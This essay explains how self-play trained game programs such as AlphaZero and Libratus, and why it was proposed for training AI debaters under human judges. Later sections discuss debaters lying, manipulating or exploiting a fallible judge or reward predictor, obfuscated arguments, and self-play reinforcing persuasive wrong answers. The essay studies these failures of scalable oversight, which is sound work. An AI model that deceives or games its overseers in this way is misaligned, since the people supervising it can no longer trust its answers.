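# Self-play in Go, chess and poker as the model for training AI debaters

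## How programs learn Go, chess and poker by playing themselves

In self-play, a program plays both sides of a game and learns from the results. The method needs no human opponents and, in its purest form, no records of human games. From 2016, programs trained wholly or partly this way beat the best human players at Go and two-player poker, and the strongest existing programs at chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

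In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), three researchers at OpenAI, proposed using self-play to train AI systems to debate. Two systems argue over a question, and a human judge picks the winner. The researchers wanted a way to supervise AI on questions too hard for a person to check directly. Citing Go and chess as precedents, they expected debaters trained against copies of themselves to come close to optimal play, in the exact sense that game theory gives the term.

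### Zero-sum games and optimal play

Go, chess and two-player poker are zero-sum games, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss. If a win counts as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, the two players' results always add up to zero. Some authors count a win as 1 and a loss as 0, so the results add up to one. This doesn't change how anyone should play, as Schmid (2021) points out in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, a doctoral thesis that sets out most of the definitions below.

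A strategy, which machine-learning researchers usually call a "policy", specifies what a player does in every situation that could come up. It can involve chance, such as bluffing with a particular hand one time in five. In game theory, the best response to a fixed opponent is the strategy that does best against that opponent. In a game without hidden information, finding it is simple in principle. One works backwards from the ends of the game, choosing the most valuable move at each of one's own turns and, at each of the opponent's turns, averaging the values of the possible moves, weighted by the known probability that the opponent plays each one.

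The difficulty is that players seldom know their opponent's strategy. Schmid illustrates this with a choice between two chess moves. One wins a pawn whatever the reply. The other wins a rook against almost every reply, but there is a single reply that costs a queen. A player who plans for the worst case takes the pawn. Optimal play applies that caution to the whole game: it is the strategy that secures the best guaranteed result against any opponent. It also goes by the name of minimax play, after a theorem that John von Neumann proved in 1928. Write $v_1(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ for player 1's average result when the players use strategies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$. The most that player 1 can guarantee is then

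$$\max_{\pi_1}\min_{\pi_2} v_1(\pi_1,\pi_2)$$

and the lowest level to which player 2 can hold player 1 is

$$\min_{\pi_2}\max_{\pi_1} v_1(\pi_1,\pi_2)$$

Von Neumann proved that these two numbers are always equal. The game therefore has a single value, written $v^*$, which each player can secure no matter what the other does.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing only their own, so each strategy is a best response to the other. In two-player zero-sum games, this is equivalent to both players playing optimally. To see why equilibrium strategies are optimal, suppose player 1 had another strategy with a better guaranteed result. Player 1 could gain by switching to it, since the guarantee holds against every opponent, so the pair would not be an equilibrium. The converse, that two optimal strategies always form an equilibrium, follows from von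 Neumann's theorem.

If a two-player zero-sum game has several equilibria, a player's strategy from one also forms an equilibrium with the opponent's strategy from another, as *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) notes. A player can therefore work out an optimal strategy without guessing which equilibrium the opponent has chosen. These properties no longer hold with three or more players, or in games where both sides can gain together, and Schmid finds no agreed substitute for them.

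The guarantee is only that someone who plays optimally as both White and Black cannot lose on average to anyone. Optimal play may fail to exploit many of a weak opponent's mistakes, and a strategy aimed at that opponent would then win far more.

Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of optimal play. It is the value of the game minus the strategy's result against its best response. In the notation of Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, player $i$'s shortfall is

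$$\delta_i(\pi_i) = v_i^* - v_i(\pi_i, b(\pi_i))$$

where $b(\pi_i)$ is the best response to $\pi_i$. For a pair of strategies, one averages the two players' shortfalls. Rock-paper-scissors has a value of 0. Always playing rock loses every game to paper, so its exploitability is 0 − (−1) = 1. Mixing the three equally averages 0 against anybody, so nobody can exploit it at all.

Exploitability measures a program's distance from optimal play, which is different from its strength against ordinary opponents. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Each loses every game to its best response, so the two have the same exploitability, although the first is plainly the better player.

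A program's strength is easy to observe, but its exploitability, the amount the best possible opponent would win against it, is hard to measure. Computing it exactly requires a pass through the entire tree of possible games. That is barely feasible for the simplest widely studied form of two-player Texas hold'em, with about $10^{14}$ decision points, and infeasible for Go, with about $10^{170}$. For large games, researchers freeze the program and train an opponent to beat it. The opponent's winnings are a lower bound on exploitability, since the best possible opponent might win more.

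### AlphaZero's training loop

AlphaZero, from the AI company DeepMind, is the clearest example of self-play and the one the debate proposal relies on most. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how one algorithm was applied to chess, shogi and Go, with a separate copy trained for each game, starting from random play. The program has two parts, a neural network that evaluates positions and a tree search that looks ahead through possible moves and replies. Its immediate predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, worked in nearly the same way, and *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) explains the search in more detail.

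1. **The network evaluates a position.** It takes in the board $s$ and gives two outputs: a probability $p_a$ for each move $a$, and a number $v$ that estimates the final result for the player whose turn it is. At the start of training the network's weights are random, so both outputs are worthless. The rules supply the list of legal moves. The program sets the probability of every illegal move to zero and rescales the rest.

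2. **Tree search improves on the network's probabilities.** Before each move in training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations, each of which walks down the tree of continuations from the current position. At every position along the way it takes the move with the highest $Q(s,a)+U(s,a)$. $Q$ is the average evaluation of the positions that earlier simulations found beyond that move. $U$ is a bonus proportional to $P(s,a)/(1+N(s,a))$, where $P$ is the network's own probability for the move and $N$ counts earlier visits to it. The bonus steers the search towards moves that the network favours, and then shrinks as the visits pile up. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once, and the search adds that evaluation to the averages for all the moves that led there. At the end, the visit counts become a fresh set of move probabilities, $\pi$. The rules supply the position that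 follows from each move, tell the program whether the game is over there, and in that case fix the score.

3. **The program plays a whole game against itself.** It draws each move from the search probabilities $\pi$, for both sides, with some added noise so that it tries unfamiliar moves. The rules determine when the game ends and who has won, which gives the result $z$: +1, 0 or −1. Chess and shogi games that run past a maximum length count as draws, and Go games that do so end and receive a score on the spot.

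4. **Training moves the network towards the search and the result.** For positions from these games, gradient descent adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term shrinks as the estimate $v$ approaches the actual result $z$, which is determined by the rules of the game. The second shrinks as the network's probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ approach those of the search. The third keeps the weights small.

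5. **The updated network plays the next games.** AlphaZero puts the latest weights to use at once. AlphaGo Zero was more cautious: a new network took over only after it had beaten the best earlier one by a set margin.

The loop works because the network plays much better with search than without it. In tests of AlphaGo Zero, the network alone, which picked its most probable move, reached a rating of 3,055 on the Elo scale. With search it reached 5,185. A lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four, so with a lead of more than 2,000 the version with search should win almost every game. The network therefore always has a much stronger player to imitate, and as the network improves, the search it guides gets stronger too. In *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's announcement of the program, Silver and Hassabis (2017) describe the improvement in each round as small.

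Imitating the search would not be enough on its own, because the search averages the network's own evaluations, which are noise at first. The final score $z$ ties these evaluations to the game, as do the scores that the search picks up whenever a simulation reaches a finished game. Everything the program learns about good and bad positions therefore comes from scores that the rules assign.

These scores take almost no work to produce, so a program can train on millions of games. AlphaZero trained on 44 million games of chess in nine hours and 21 million games of Go in 34 hours, without anyone having to look at the games. It used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate them.

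### The record against human players

Computers beat the best human chess players well before they relied much on self-play. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on learning in games, recounts how IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue combined a very fast search with hand-written rules for judging positions. That approach was much less successful in Go, and as late as 2015 experts thought a program of grandmaster strength was at least ten years away.

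DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. It then beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one in a Seoul match that ended on 15 March 2016. AlphaGo learned only partly through self-play, which refined a network that had first learned to predict the moves of human experts. A later version, AlphaGo Master, won all 60 of its online games against top professionals in January 2017, and AlphaGo also beat the champion Ke Jie that year.

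AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, learned without human games. After three days of self-play, it beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. A larger network trained for 40 days beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human expert games to see what self-play contributed. That network predicted professionals' moves better, but the self-taught player was beating it within a day of training, so self-play had not simply produced a closer copy of human Go.

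AlphaZero followed in December 2017. It played only other programs, so the evidence that it outplays humans is indirect, but there is little doubt that it does. In 100-game matches, it beat Stockfish, a chess program already well beyond human level, with 28 wins and 72 draws. It beat Elmo, then the champion shogi program, with 90 wins and 8 losses, and the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero at Go with 60 wins and 40 losses. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, so its advantage lay in choosing which positions to examine.

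Poker programs beat professionals in the same period, at heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em. In this two-player game, each player holds two private cards, further cards appear face up on the table, and players can bet almost any amount. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reported a program that beat professional players over 44,000 hands. In January 2017 Libratus, which Brown and Sandholm (2017) built at Carnegie Mellon University, played four top specialists for 20 days and 120,000 hands. It won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands, according to The Gradient's *Libratus*. A big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) later introduced ReBeL, which is closer to AlphaZero in design and also beat a top professional.

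### Why poker needs other methods

AlphaZero's search fails in games with hidden information. Consider rock-paper-scissors with the stakes doubled whenever either player chooses scissors. The optimal strategy is to play rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. Against an opponent who does this, all three moves have an average value of zero. Brown and colleagues consider a program that looks one move ahead and compares these values, as it would in chess. It has no reason to prefer the optimal mix to always playing rock, which an opponent would soon exploit. In chess or Go, a position's value does not depend on how the players reached it, and there is always an optimal strategy without randomness. In poker, the value of an action depends on how often the player takes it. For example, a bluff works only if the player does not always bluff. A program also cannot solve one situation in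 isolation, because what an opponent's bet reveals depends on how that opponent would have played other cards. Poker programs still play against themselves, but they have to compute probabilities that are consistent across the whole game.

### The debate game

The debate game of Irving and colleagues has no board and no cards. In its simplest form it runs as follows:

1. Both debaters receive a question $q$.
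2. Each states an answer, $a_0$ and $a_1$. The answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements $s_0, s_1, \ldots, s_{n-1}$, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater wins.
5. The game is zero-sum, and each debater tries to maximise its own probability of winning.

The judge must be told what counts as winning. Irving and colleagues suggest choosing the debater "who said the most useful true thing". The two debaters' probabilities of winning add up to one, so after a shift in the scoring the game fits the definitions above and has optimal strategies and best responses like any other such game.

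"AI safety via debate" uses the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer to the judge. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater sees nothing more to say that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. A debater who changes answers partway through loses. If Alice responded to Bali by proposing Hawaii, Bob should win, because Bali was already a sufficient reply to Alaska. People seldom argue this way, but the rule keeps each debate to a single line of argument that a judge can follow.

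These debates are mainly for training. Once the debaters have learned to play well, a user can get an answer to a question without running the debate, just as one can get a move from AlphaZero without playing out the game. During training, statements correspond to AlphaZero's moves, and the debaters learn from the verdict as AlphaZero learns from the game result $z$. Irving and colleagues also assume that optimal play in this game is honest. This assumption concerns judges and arguments, and is separate from whether self-play can bring debaters anywhere near optimal play.

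## The case for training debaters the same way

The argument of Irving and colleagues rests on three claims:

1. Optimal play in the debate game is honest.
2. Self-play brings debaters close to optimal play.
3. Debaters who play close to optimally are close to honest.

The case for honesty begins with the conjecture that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is right, a debater who lies will lose to an opponent who knows how to expose the lie, and both sides do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. Whether the conjecture holds depends on the judge and the question. Even if optimal play is honest, no practical system will play optimally, so the proposal works only if training gets debaters close to optimal play and they stay honest despite falling short of it. Irving and colleagues cited games, especially Go, as evidence that training can get close.

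### The Go example

When AlphaZero recommends a move in Go, a novice cannot tell whether the move is good, and experts may not do much better. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, point out that some of AlphaGo's moves looked strange or wrong to experts, so DeepMind could not have trained it by rewarding moves that experts approved of. Irving and colleagues suggest checking a move by having a second copy of AlphaZero choose the best reply, the first copy answer that, and so on until the game ends. The novice then only has to see who has the higher score.

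To see why this works, take the claim that a certain move wins for Black. Written out in full, it says that Black has a move $x_0$ such that, for every reply $x_1$ by White, Black has a further move $x_2$, and so on to the end of the game, where Black is ahead on the final count:

$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2 \cdots H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots)$$

Here $q$ is the position and $H$ is the count. Checking directly that Black can win would mean going through the whole tree of possible games, which nobody can do. But two perfect players can settle the claim in one game, because White will play a refutation if there is one, and otherwise Black will have a winning answer to every move. Between strong but imperfect players, the result is only evidence, since White may have missed a refutation or Black may have lost a winning position. The better each player is at finding the other's mistakes,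 the stronger that evidence is.

Irving and colleagues describe AlphaZero as their debate model with the rules of Go in place of the human judge. The rules contain no knowledge of strategy, yet they were enough to train a player far stronger than any human. So a judge can supervise players much stronger than itself, as long as it can tell at the end who won. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) give the same explanation of AlphaZero's success in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*.

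A debate likewise follows one path through the tree of possible arguments, with each debater picking the statements most damaging to the other side. If the debaters are strong enough, there is no need to examine the other paths.

### How strong the debaters have to be

Irving and colleagues support the comparison with a theorem. They replace the human judge with a computer program that must finish in polynomial time, which means its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Such a judge can answer only relatively easy questions on its own, but with two debaters who play optimally, it can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play in Go belongs to this class if the rules limit the length of the game.

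One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Alice states how many primes there are below $2^n$, and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her figure for at least one of the halves is wrong, and Bob picks a half where it is. Alice splits that half in two, Bob chooses again, and after $n$ rounds they reach a single number, which the judge tests for primality. For primes below about a billion, this takes 30 rounds, and the judge has to do some addition and one test.

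The judge has little to do because Bob does the hard computation. To point to the wrong half, Bob has to know the right count, and the fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly $2^{n/2}$ steps, or about $10^{30}$ for $n = 200$. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power. A real Bob might be sure that Alice had made a mistake somewhere but have no way to find it.

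In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving said that the argument that short debates can settle large questions "leans a whole lot on debaters being very strong". Suppose Alice says there are no black swans, when exactly one exists. An opponent strong enough to find it wins by pointing to it, but an opponent who can't find it loses even though Alice's claim is false.

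### Why self-play looked like the way to get there

In the same interview, Irving explained how AlphaGo had led to the idea of debate. He had been thinking about AI systems that give answers too complicated for a human supervisor to assess. One could train a second system to explain the answers, but its explanations might be hard to follow as well, which would call for a system to explain the explanations, and so on without end. AlphaGo suggested a way out. If one system looks for flaws in an answer and another looks for flaws in those flaws, the chain becomes a zero-sum game, and machine learning had just proved very good at zero-sum games. Irving had also worried that spelling out the reasoning behind an answer would cost too much to compete with less safe methods. In AlphaGo, deliberate tree search was part of what made training work. (This describes AlphaGo Zero better than the version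 that beat Lee Sedol.)

Irving and colleagues expected debate to inherit several advantages from self-play. Each debater's opponent improves as the debater does. If both debaters, Alice and Bob, start by making random statements, Alice only needs to be better than random to win. As she improves, Bob must improve too. Nobody has to prepare increasingly difficult exercises, and the debaters still have challenging opponents after they become better than any human.

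Self-play also keeps the two sides equally strong, because a single network can argue both sides with the same weights. Equal strength matters more in debate than in Go, because a much stronger debater may be able to tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. Speaking first or last could still be an advantage, but researchers could measure and offset it, for instance with something like komi, the extra points that the second player receives in Go.

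Finally, researchers could apply to debate the methods and theory they had already developed for games. Irving and colleagues give Go, chess, shogi and the video game Dota 2 as examples. They also mention generative adversarial networks, which produce images by training one network to make pictures and another to tell them from real ones. They do not mention poker, although DeepStack and Libratus had beaten professionals the year before. Irving told the Future of Life Institute that he preferred games like Go because the algorithms for poker were much more complicated and did not work as well. He liked that debate is a two-player zero-sum game of perfect information, meaning that nothing is hidden from either player.

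Some theory supports this preference. If a two-player zero-sum game is small enough to write out as a table, a computer can find an equilibrium in polynomial time. With more players, or when both sides can gain together, the problem falls into a class called PPAD, for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm. That is a reason to give debate two players with opposed interests, but it does not distinguish Go from poker, because two-player poker is also zero-sum.

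It is less clear whether debate has perfect information. In Kovařík and Carey's model, it has perfect information once the debaters have chosen their answers, because each hears every statement the other makes. But Irving and colleagues note that debaters cannot see each other's thoughts. This would not matter if debaters had unlimited computing power, because each could work out everything the other might know. Real debaters can't do this, so for them debate partly resembles a game with hidden information.

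### The MNIST experiment

Language models were too weak to debate in 2018, so Irving and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, for the one machine-learning experiment in their paper. The debaters see the whole image, but the judge sees only a few of its pixels. The image stands for everything the debaters know and the judge does not, and each pixel stands for a statement.

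The judge is a small neural network. Irving and colleagues trained it in advance to recognise digits from a handful of randomly chosen nonzero pixels, and then froze it. With six random pixels it named the right digit 59.4% of the time, and with four, 48.2%. The debate then went as follows:

1. One player is assigned to be honest and argues for the true digit. The other is assigned to lie and names a wrong digit.
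2. They take turns revealing one nonzero pixel each, up to a total of six or four. They can choose which pixels to show but cannot misreport them.
3. The judge sees the revealed pixels and rates all ten digits. The player whose digit has the higher rating wins.

To favor the liar, Irving and colleagues played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies about an image, and counted the honest player as the winner only if it won all nine games. They also tried a version in which the liar did not have to name a digit in advance and won whenever the judge picked a wrong digit.

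| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest player wins, liar not committed to a digit | Honest player wins, liar commits in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

These are averages over games in which the honest player went first and games in which the liar did. Moving second helped the honest player a little. With six pixels and a liar committed to one answer, the honest player won 90.4% of the images when moving second and 87.4% when moving first. Letting the liar change the story partway through made a much bigger difference in the liar's favor, which supports the rule that a debater who switches answers loses. The lies that succeeded were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues think this may be because players could reveal only nonzero pixels, so the honest player could not refute an 8 by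 pointing to a blank spot where an 8 would have had ink.

Honesty therefore had a clear advantage in this game, even against a liar who searched hard for misleading pixels. Part of the improvement over random pixels must come just from letting a player who knows the digit choose half of them. The result supports the claim that optimal play is honest, at least for this judge and this simple kind of argument.

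The experiment does not show whether self-play finds optimal play, because the players did not learn anything. They used tree search alone, with no trained network to guide it. For each move, the search ran 10,000 simulations, each of which played the game to its end and got the judge's verdict. There was a six-move game for each of nine lies, and each game was played three times to reduce noise, so the judge gave about 1.6 million verdicts for one image. A frozen neural network can give that many verdicts but a human judge cannot, so debaters judged by humans would have to learn from far fewer and apply what they learned to new questions. Irving and colleagues say that their players model the limiting case of debaters who make no errors in doing so.

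They also tried a game in which human debaters argued in words over whether a hidden picture showed a cat or a dog. Each debater could reveal one pixel to the judge. The honest debater usually won, but these trials were informal. Language-model debaters trained by self-play came much later, for example in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI model supplies the reward.

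### Doubts about convergence and near-optimal play

Irving and colleagues acknowledged that they knew of no theory explaining why self-play should converge stably to optimal play. In OpenAI's announcement of the proposal, they wrote that self-play had worked well in practice for Go and other games but had no theoretical guarantees. They could imagine debaters going in circles, for example by becoming honest, forgetting how to expose lies, and then finding that lying worked again. They argued that all competitive training faces such questions, and that debate would benefit from any progress on them.

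Irving and colleagues were also unsure how debaters would behave near the equilibrium. They hoped that debaters close to optimal play would still try to be honest, and might sometimes miss an argument but wouldn't set out to mislead. They called this hope "far from a solid argument". They treated it as separate from the question of convergence, because training might bring debaters close to optimal play and still leave them dishonest in ways that matter.

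One worry comes from Go, where a player who is behind will often start a large, risky fight. This makes the final score worse on average, but only winning counts, and the fight offers some chance of a win. A losing debater has the same incentive to take risks. It might search for an unlikely but sound argument, which would be useful, or it might try something misleading and hope the opponent misses it. The misleading argument would gain nothing against a perfect opponent, but it sometimes works against one who is merely strong.

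Irving returned to the subject in another podcast interview, AXRP's *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (2022). The host, Daniel Filan, asked whether it was dangerous to let debaters learn a lot about their human judge, since they might use that knowledge to manipulate the judge. Irving replied that he would not feel safe with a malicious debater whose only weakness was a poor understanding of humans. He wanted debate to be safe "because the game is being played well" and because its equilibrium is honest behaviour. On this view, the safety of the system depends on how close self-play brings the debaters to that equilibrium. Irving also said that he had not yet built the full system, with long debates over many rounds, and that most of the major uncertainties remained.

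### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues later gave the case for self-play a firmer basis. They started from the weakness shown by the prime-counting example, that the 2018 theorem depends on debaters having unlimited computing power. If both debaters have realistic limits, a dishonest one may be able to quickly construct an argument that would take the honest one impossibly long to refute. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano named this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020. Where this problem arises, optimal play need not be honest, so self-play could train debaters to be dishonest.

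Doubly-efficient debate requires the first debater to write out all its reasoning in steps that a person could check. In one example, the first debater reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn and records each judgement along the way, such as a 75% probability that a human rater would find a certain study flawed. The second debater reads along and may stop the debate at any step it thinks is wrong. Human raters then assess that step. If the share who find the study flawed is close enough to 75%, the first debater wins. Otherwise, the second does.

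The honest side can follow this procedure with a realistic amount of computation, even if the dishonest side has unlimited computation. The number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the review, provided that small shifts in individual judgements cannot add up to a large change in the conclusion.

In an appendix, Brown-Cohen and colleagues restate the result in terms of games. For each question, the debate is a two-player zero-sum game in which the first debater's payoff is the probability that the judge accepts its claim. The first debater has a strategy that wins with probability at least 3/5 against any opponent if the claim is true, and the second debater has one if it is false. Either way, the honest side has the better guaranteed result, and they offer this as a justification for training debaters through self-play.

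The result also helps with the gap between optimal and near-optimal play. Suppose that the first debater chooses which answer to defend, and that the same margin holds for every question: it can guarantee winning with probability 3/5 if it is honest, and the best response holds it to 2/5 if it lies. If it lies on a share $p$ of the questions, its result against the best response falls short of the value of the game by at least

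$$p\left(\tfrac{3}{5}-\tfrac{2}{5}\right)=\tfrac{p}{5}$$

This shortfall is the debater's exploitability. A debater with an exploitability of 0.01 could therefore lie on at most 5% of questions. So near-optimal play, in the sense of low exploitability, is nearly honest here. A high win rate against copies of itself or other debaters would not support the same conclusion.

The theorem shows that a good honest strategy exists and that real debaters could carry it out, but not that self-play finds it. The result also requires debaters to give up the ability to focus on one small part of an argument without writing out all the rest. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) describe this as a significant sacrifice in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*.

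Their 2025 design restores that ability for arguments that don't depend on tiny changes in the probability of any one part. In exchange, it has a weaker guarantee against dishonesty: any fixed dishonest strategy can be beaten on average, but the strategy that beats it may depend on which dishonest strategy it faces. In self-play both sides keep changing, so the second debater would be trying to beat a strategy that keeps changing.

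*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes this dependence. Suppose Alice needs a majority of the papers in a field to support her claim, and she lists two thirds of them as doing so. If the claim is false, at least a quarter of the papers on her list do not really support it. Bob can check one at random, with at least a one in four chance of catching her, and will very likely catch her eventually if the debate is repeated. If she relies on a bare majority, such as 50 papers out of 99, he can object that a single error would overturn her conclusion, and she loses. Bob's method is the same whatever Alice does. In game theory terms, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning that it does at least as well as any other strategy against every opponent. Li and colleagues argue that training for dominant strategies is much more stable in practice. Early in training, however,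 Bob has not yet learned to check anything, so honesty may be no better for Alice than lying, though it is no worse.

All of these proofs assume that anyone can consult human judgement and that its answers define what is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow the answers to vary at random, as they would among a group of raters, but leave open whether debate still works when the judge is wrong about some questions.

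## The objection that a judge's verdict is not a score

The objection is that comparing a judge to the rules of Go leaves out the hardest part of the problem. Self-play worked in Go because the score was always right and took almost no effort to compute. A judge's verdict takes more effort to obtain and is sometimes wrong, and the debaters' reward depends on it even then.

### Rules and judges compared

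| | Go and chess | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what is legal | The rules define every legal move | The judge interprets written instructions |
| When the game ends | The rules say when | At a preset length, or when a debater resigns |
| Whether anyone can dispute the result | Everyone who applies the rules gets the same result | Two judges can disagree |
| What a result costs | Almost nothing | Minutes of a person's time, or a run of a model that stands in for one |
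| Whether training can start from random play | Yes, because random games still have a real winner | Hardly, because random statements give the judge nothing to go on |

A debate has no list of legal statements, so a program cannot rule out illegal ones as AlphaZero does with moves. Even the strict rule that debaters lose if they change their answers needs interpretation. If Alice says "Alaska" and later "southern Alaska in July", someone has to decide whether that is a new answer. The rules also differ between debates. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026) forbids new evidence in the closing speeches, while *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov et al., 2026) studies debates without a set form.

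A debate usually stops at a preset length, and one more statement might have changed the judge's mind. Irving and colleagues accept that debate is not working if each new statement still reverses the judge's opinion at the end. They point out that researchers can measure this by asking the judge for an opinion after different statements. This is a good answer to the worry about where a debate stops, but it doesn't show that the final verdict is right, since a judge may settle early on a wrong answer.

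A recount can settle a disagreement over the score of a finished Go game, but a second judge in a debate only adds a second opinion. Irving and colleagues reply that the judge need not assess the whole dispute, because the debaters narrow it down to one small step. In their example, Alice says that a proof thousands of pages long is wrong, and that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. They continue until they disagree about a single inference, such as whether one statement follows from three others that both accept. A judge who doesn't know the technical terms can still check the logic. Alice can't move her objection elsewhere, because she claimed to have found the first mistake.

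This reply is strongest for arguments that divide into steps, as proofs do. Even then, Irving and colleagues expected it to leave readers uneasy, because a debater might slip in a statement that looks logical but has a flaw the opponent misses. Many other questions depend on weighing several pieces of evidence, none of them decisive. One debater can summarise the evidence and let the other challenge any part of the summary. This works if the pieces combine by something as simple as addition, but Irving and colleagues did not know whether it works in general.

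Human verdicts cost far more than game scores. Liu and colleagues paid each judge $4.50 to decide one debate in a session of about 15 minutes. At that rate, one verdict for each of AlphaZero's 44 million training games of chess would cost about $200 million and take 11 million hours. Irving and colleagues proposed training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most debates. They expected this reward predictor to need less data than the debaters because they assumed that judging is easier than debating. But the debaters would learn to win over the predictor, including by exploiting mistakes that a person would not make. Researchers can check the predictor by comparing its verdicts with people's on the same debates, but they need fresh debates from the current debaters, since a predictor that matched people on earlier arguments may fail on new ones.

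AlphaZero could start from random play because even a random game of Go has a winner under the rules, so the result carries a little information about which moves were better. A verdict between two debaters who produce random strings of words would mostly reflect accidents, such as which string looked tidier. Debaters therefore have to start from a language model that has already learned from human text, much as the first AlphaGo started from human games.

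### What self-play optimises

*Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes how a judge's verdict becomes a reward. If the judge is 75% confident that debater A's answer is correct, A gets a small positive reward and B a small negative one. The debaters are, in the talk's words, "essentially trained to win". The hope is that evidence keeps them truthful, because they can support factual claims with material the judge can check, such as scientific papers or code that runs.

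The mathematics of zero-sum games does not require a good judge. Suppose a judge always picks the debater who spoke longer. The debate is still a zero-sum game, von Neumann's theorem still applies, and optimal play is to talk for as long as the limit allows. Perfect self-play would find that strategy. With a fallible judge, self-play therefore trains debaters toward whatever that judge rewards, and better training brings them closer to it.

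This causes no trouble in Go, where winning means having the higher score. In debate, the verdict is only a proxy for correctness, and the two can most easily differ on questions the judge cannot check. *When does debate help a weak judge* compares the incentive to that of an expert whose pay depends on how good an answer looks to a non-expert, and who therefore has reason to be as persuasive as possible. On small tasks, that often means doing good work, but on larger ones persuasiveness and quality increasingly diverge.

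Accuracy is the wrong requirement for a debate judge, as an example with invented numbers shows. A proposer answers a question, a critic attacks the answer, and the judge accepts or rejects it. The proposer earns a point if the judge accepts the answer, and the critic earns it otherwise.

| Invented case | Judge accepts correct answers | Judge accepts wrong answers | Proposer's gain from being correct | Judge's accuracy if half the answers are correct |
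|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild critic | 90% | 20% | +70 points | 85% |
| Harsh critic | 30% | 5% | +25 points | 62.5% |
| Mild critic, unusually persuasive wrong answers | 90% | 95% | −5 points | 47.5% |

In the second row, the critic has learned to exploit the judge. It is rewarded for a harsh style that makes the judge reject almost everything, including 70% of correct answers. The proposer cannot change the critic's style, and a correct answer still earns six times as much reward as a wrong one, so self-play would continue to push the proposer towards correct answers. Progress would be slower because the gap between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers has shrunk from 70 points to 25, so it takes about eight times as many verdicts to establish with the same confidence which kind of answer earns more.

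In the third row, the proposer has found a kind of wrong answer that the judge accepts 95% of the time. The incentive now favors these wrong answers over correct ones, and even a five-point advantage is enough for self-play to reinforce them. A test of the judge before training might well have missed the problem. If only one wrong answer in a thousand were of this kind, the judge's accuracy in the test would still be about 85%. Training would then make these answers common, because the judge accepts them most often.

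What matters is therefore how the judge ranks the best correct answer against the best wrong one. Write $J(a,c)$ for the probability that the judge accepts answer $a$ after hearing criticism $c$. On a given question, optimal play by the proposer is to answer correctly if

$$\max_{a\ \text{correct}}\ \min_{c}\ J(a,c)\;>\;\max_{a\ \text{wrong}}\ \min_{c}\ J(a,c)$$

The most convincing correct answer must do better than the most convincing wrong one when each faces the criticism that damages it most. Accuracy is an average over whichever answers a test includes, so it can be high when this condition fails or low when it holds.

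The size of the margin also matters, because a proposer cannot always find the correct answer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the judge accepts a well-polished wrong answer 60% of the time. With the mild critic, an honest attempt that comes out correct with probability $p$ earns on average

$$0.9p + 0.2(1-p) = 0.2 + 0.7p$$

which is less than 0.6 whenever $p$ is below about 57%. On questions that hard, polishing a wrong answer pays better than trying to find the right one, even though the judge would prefer the right one if the proposer could produce it.

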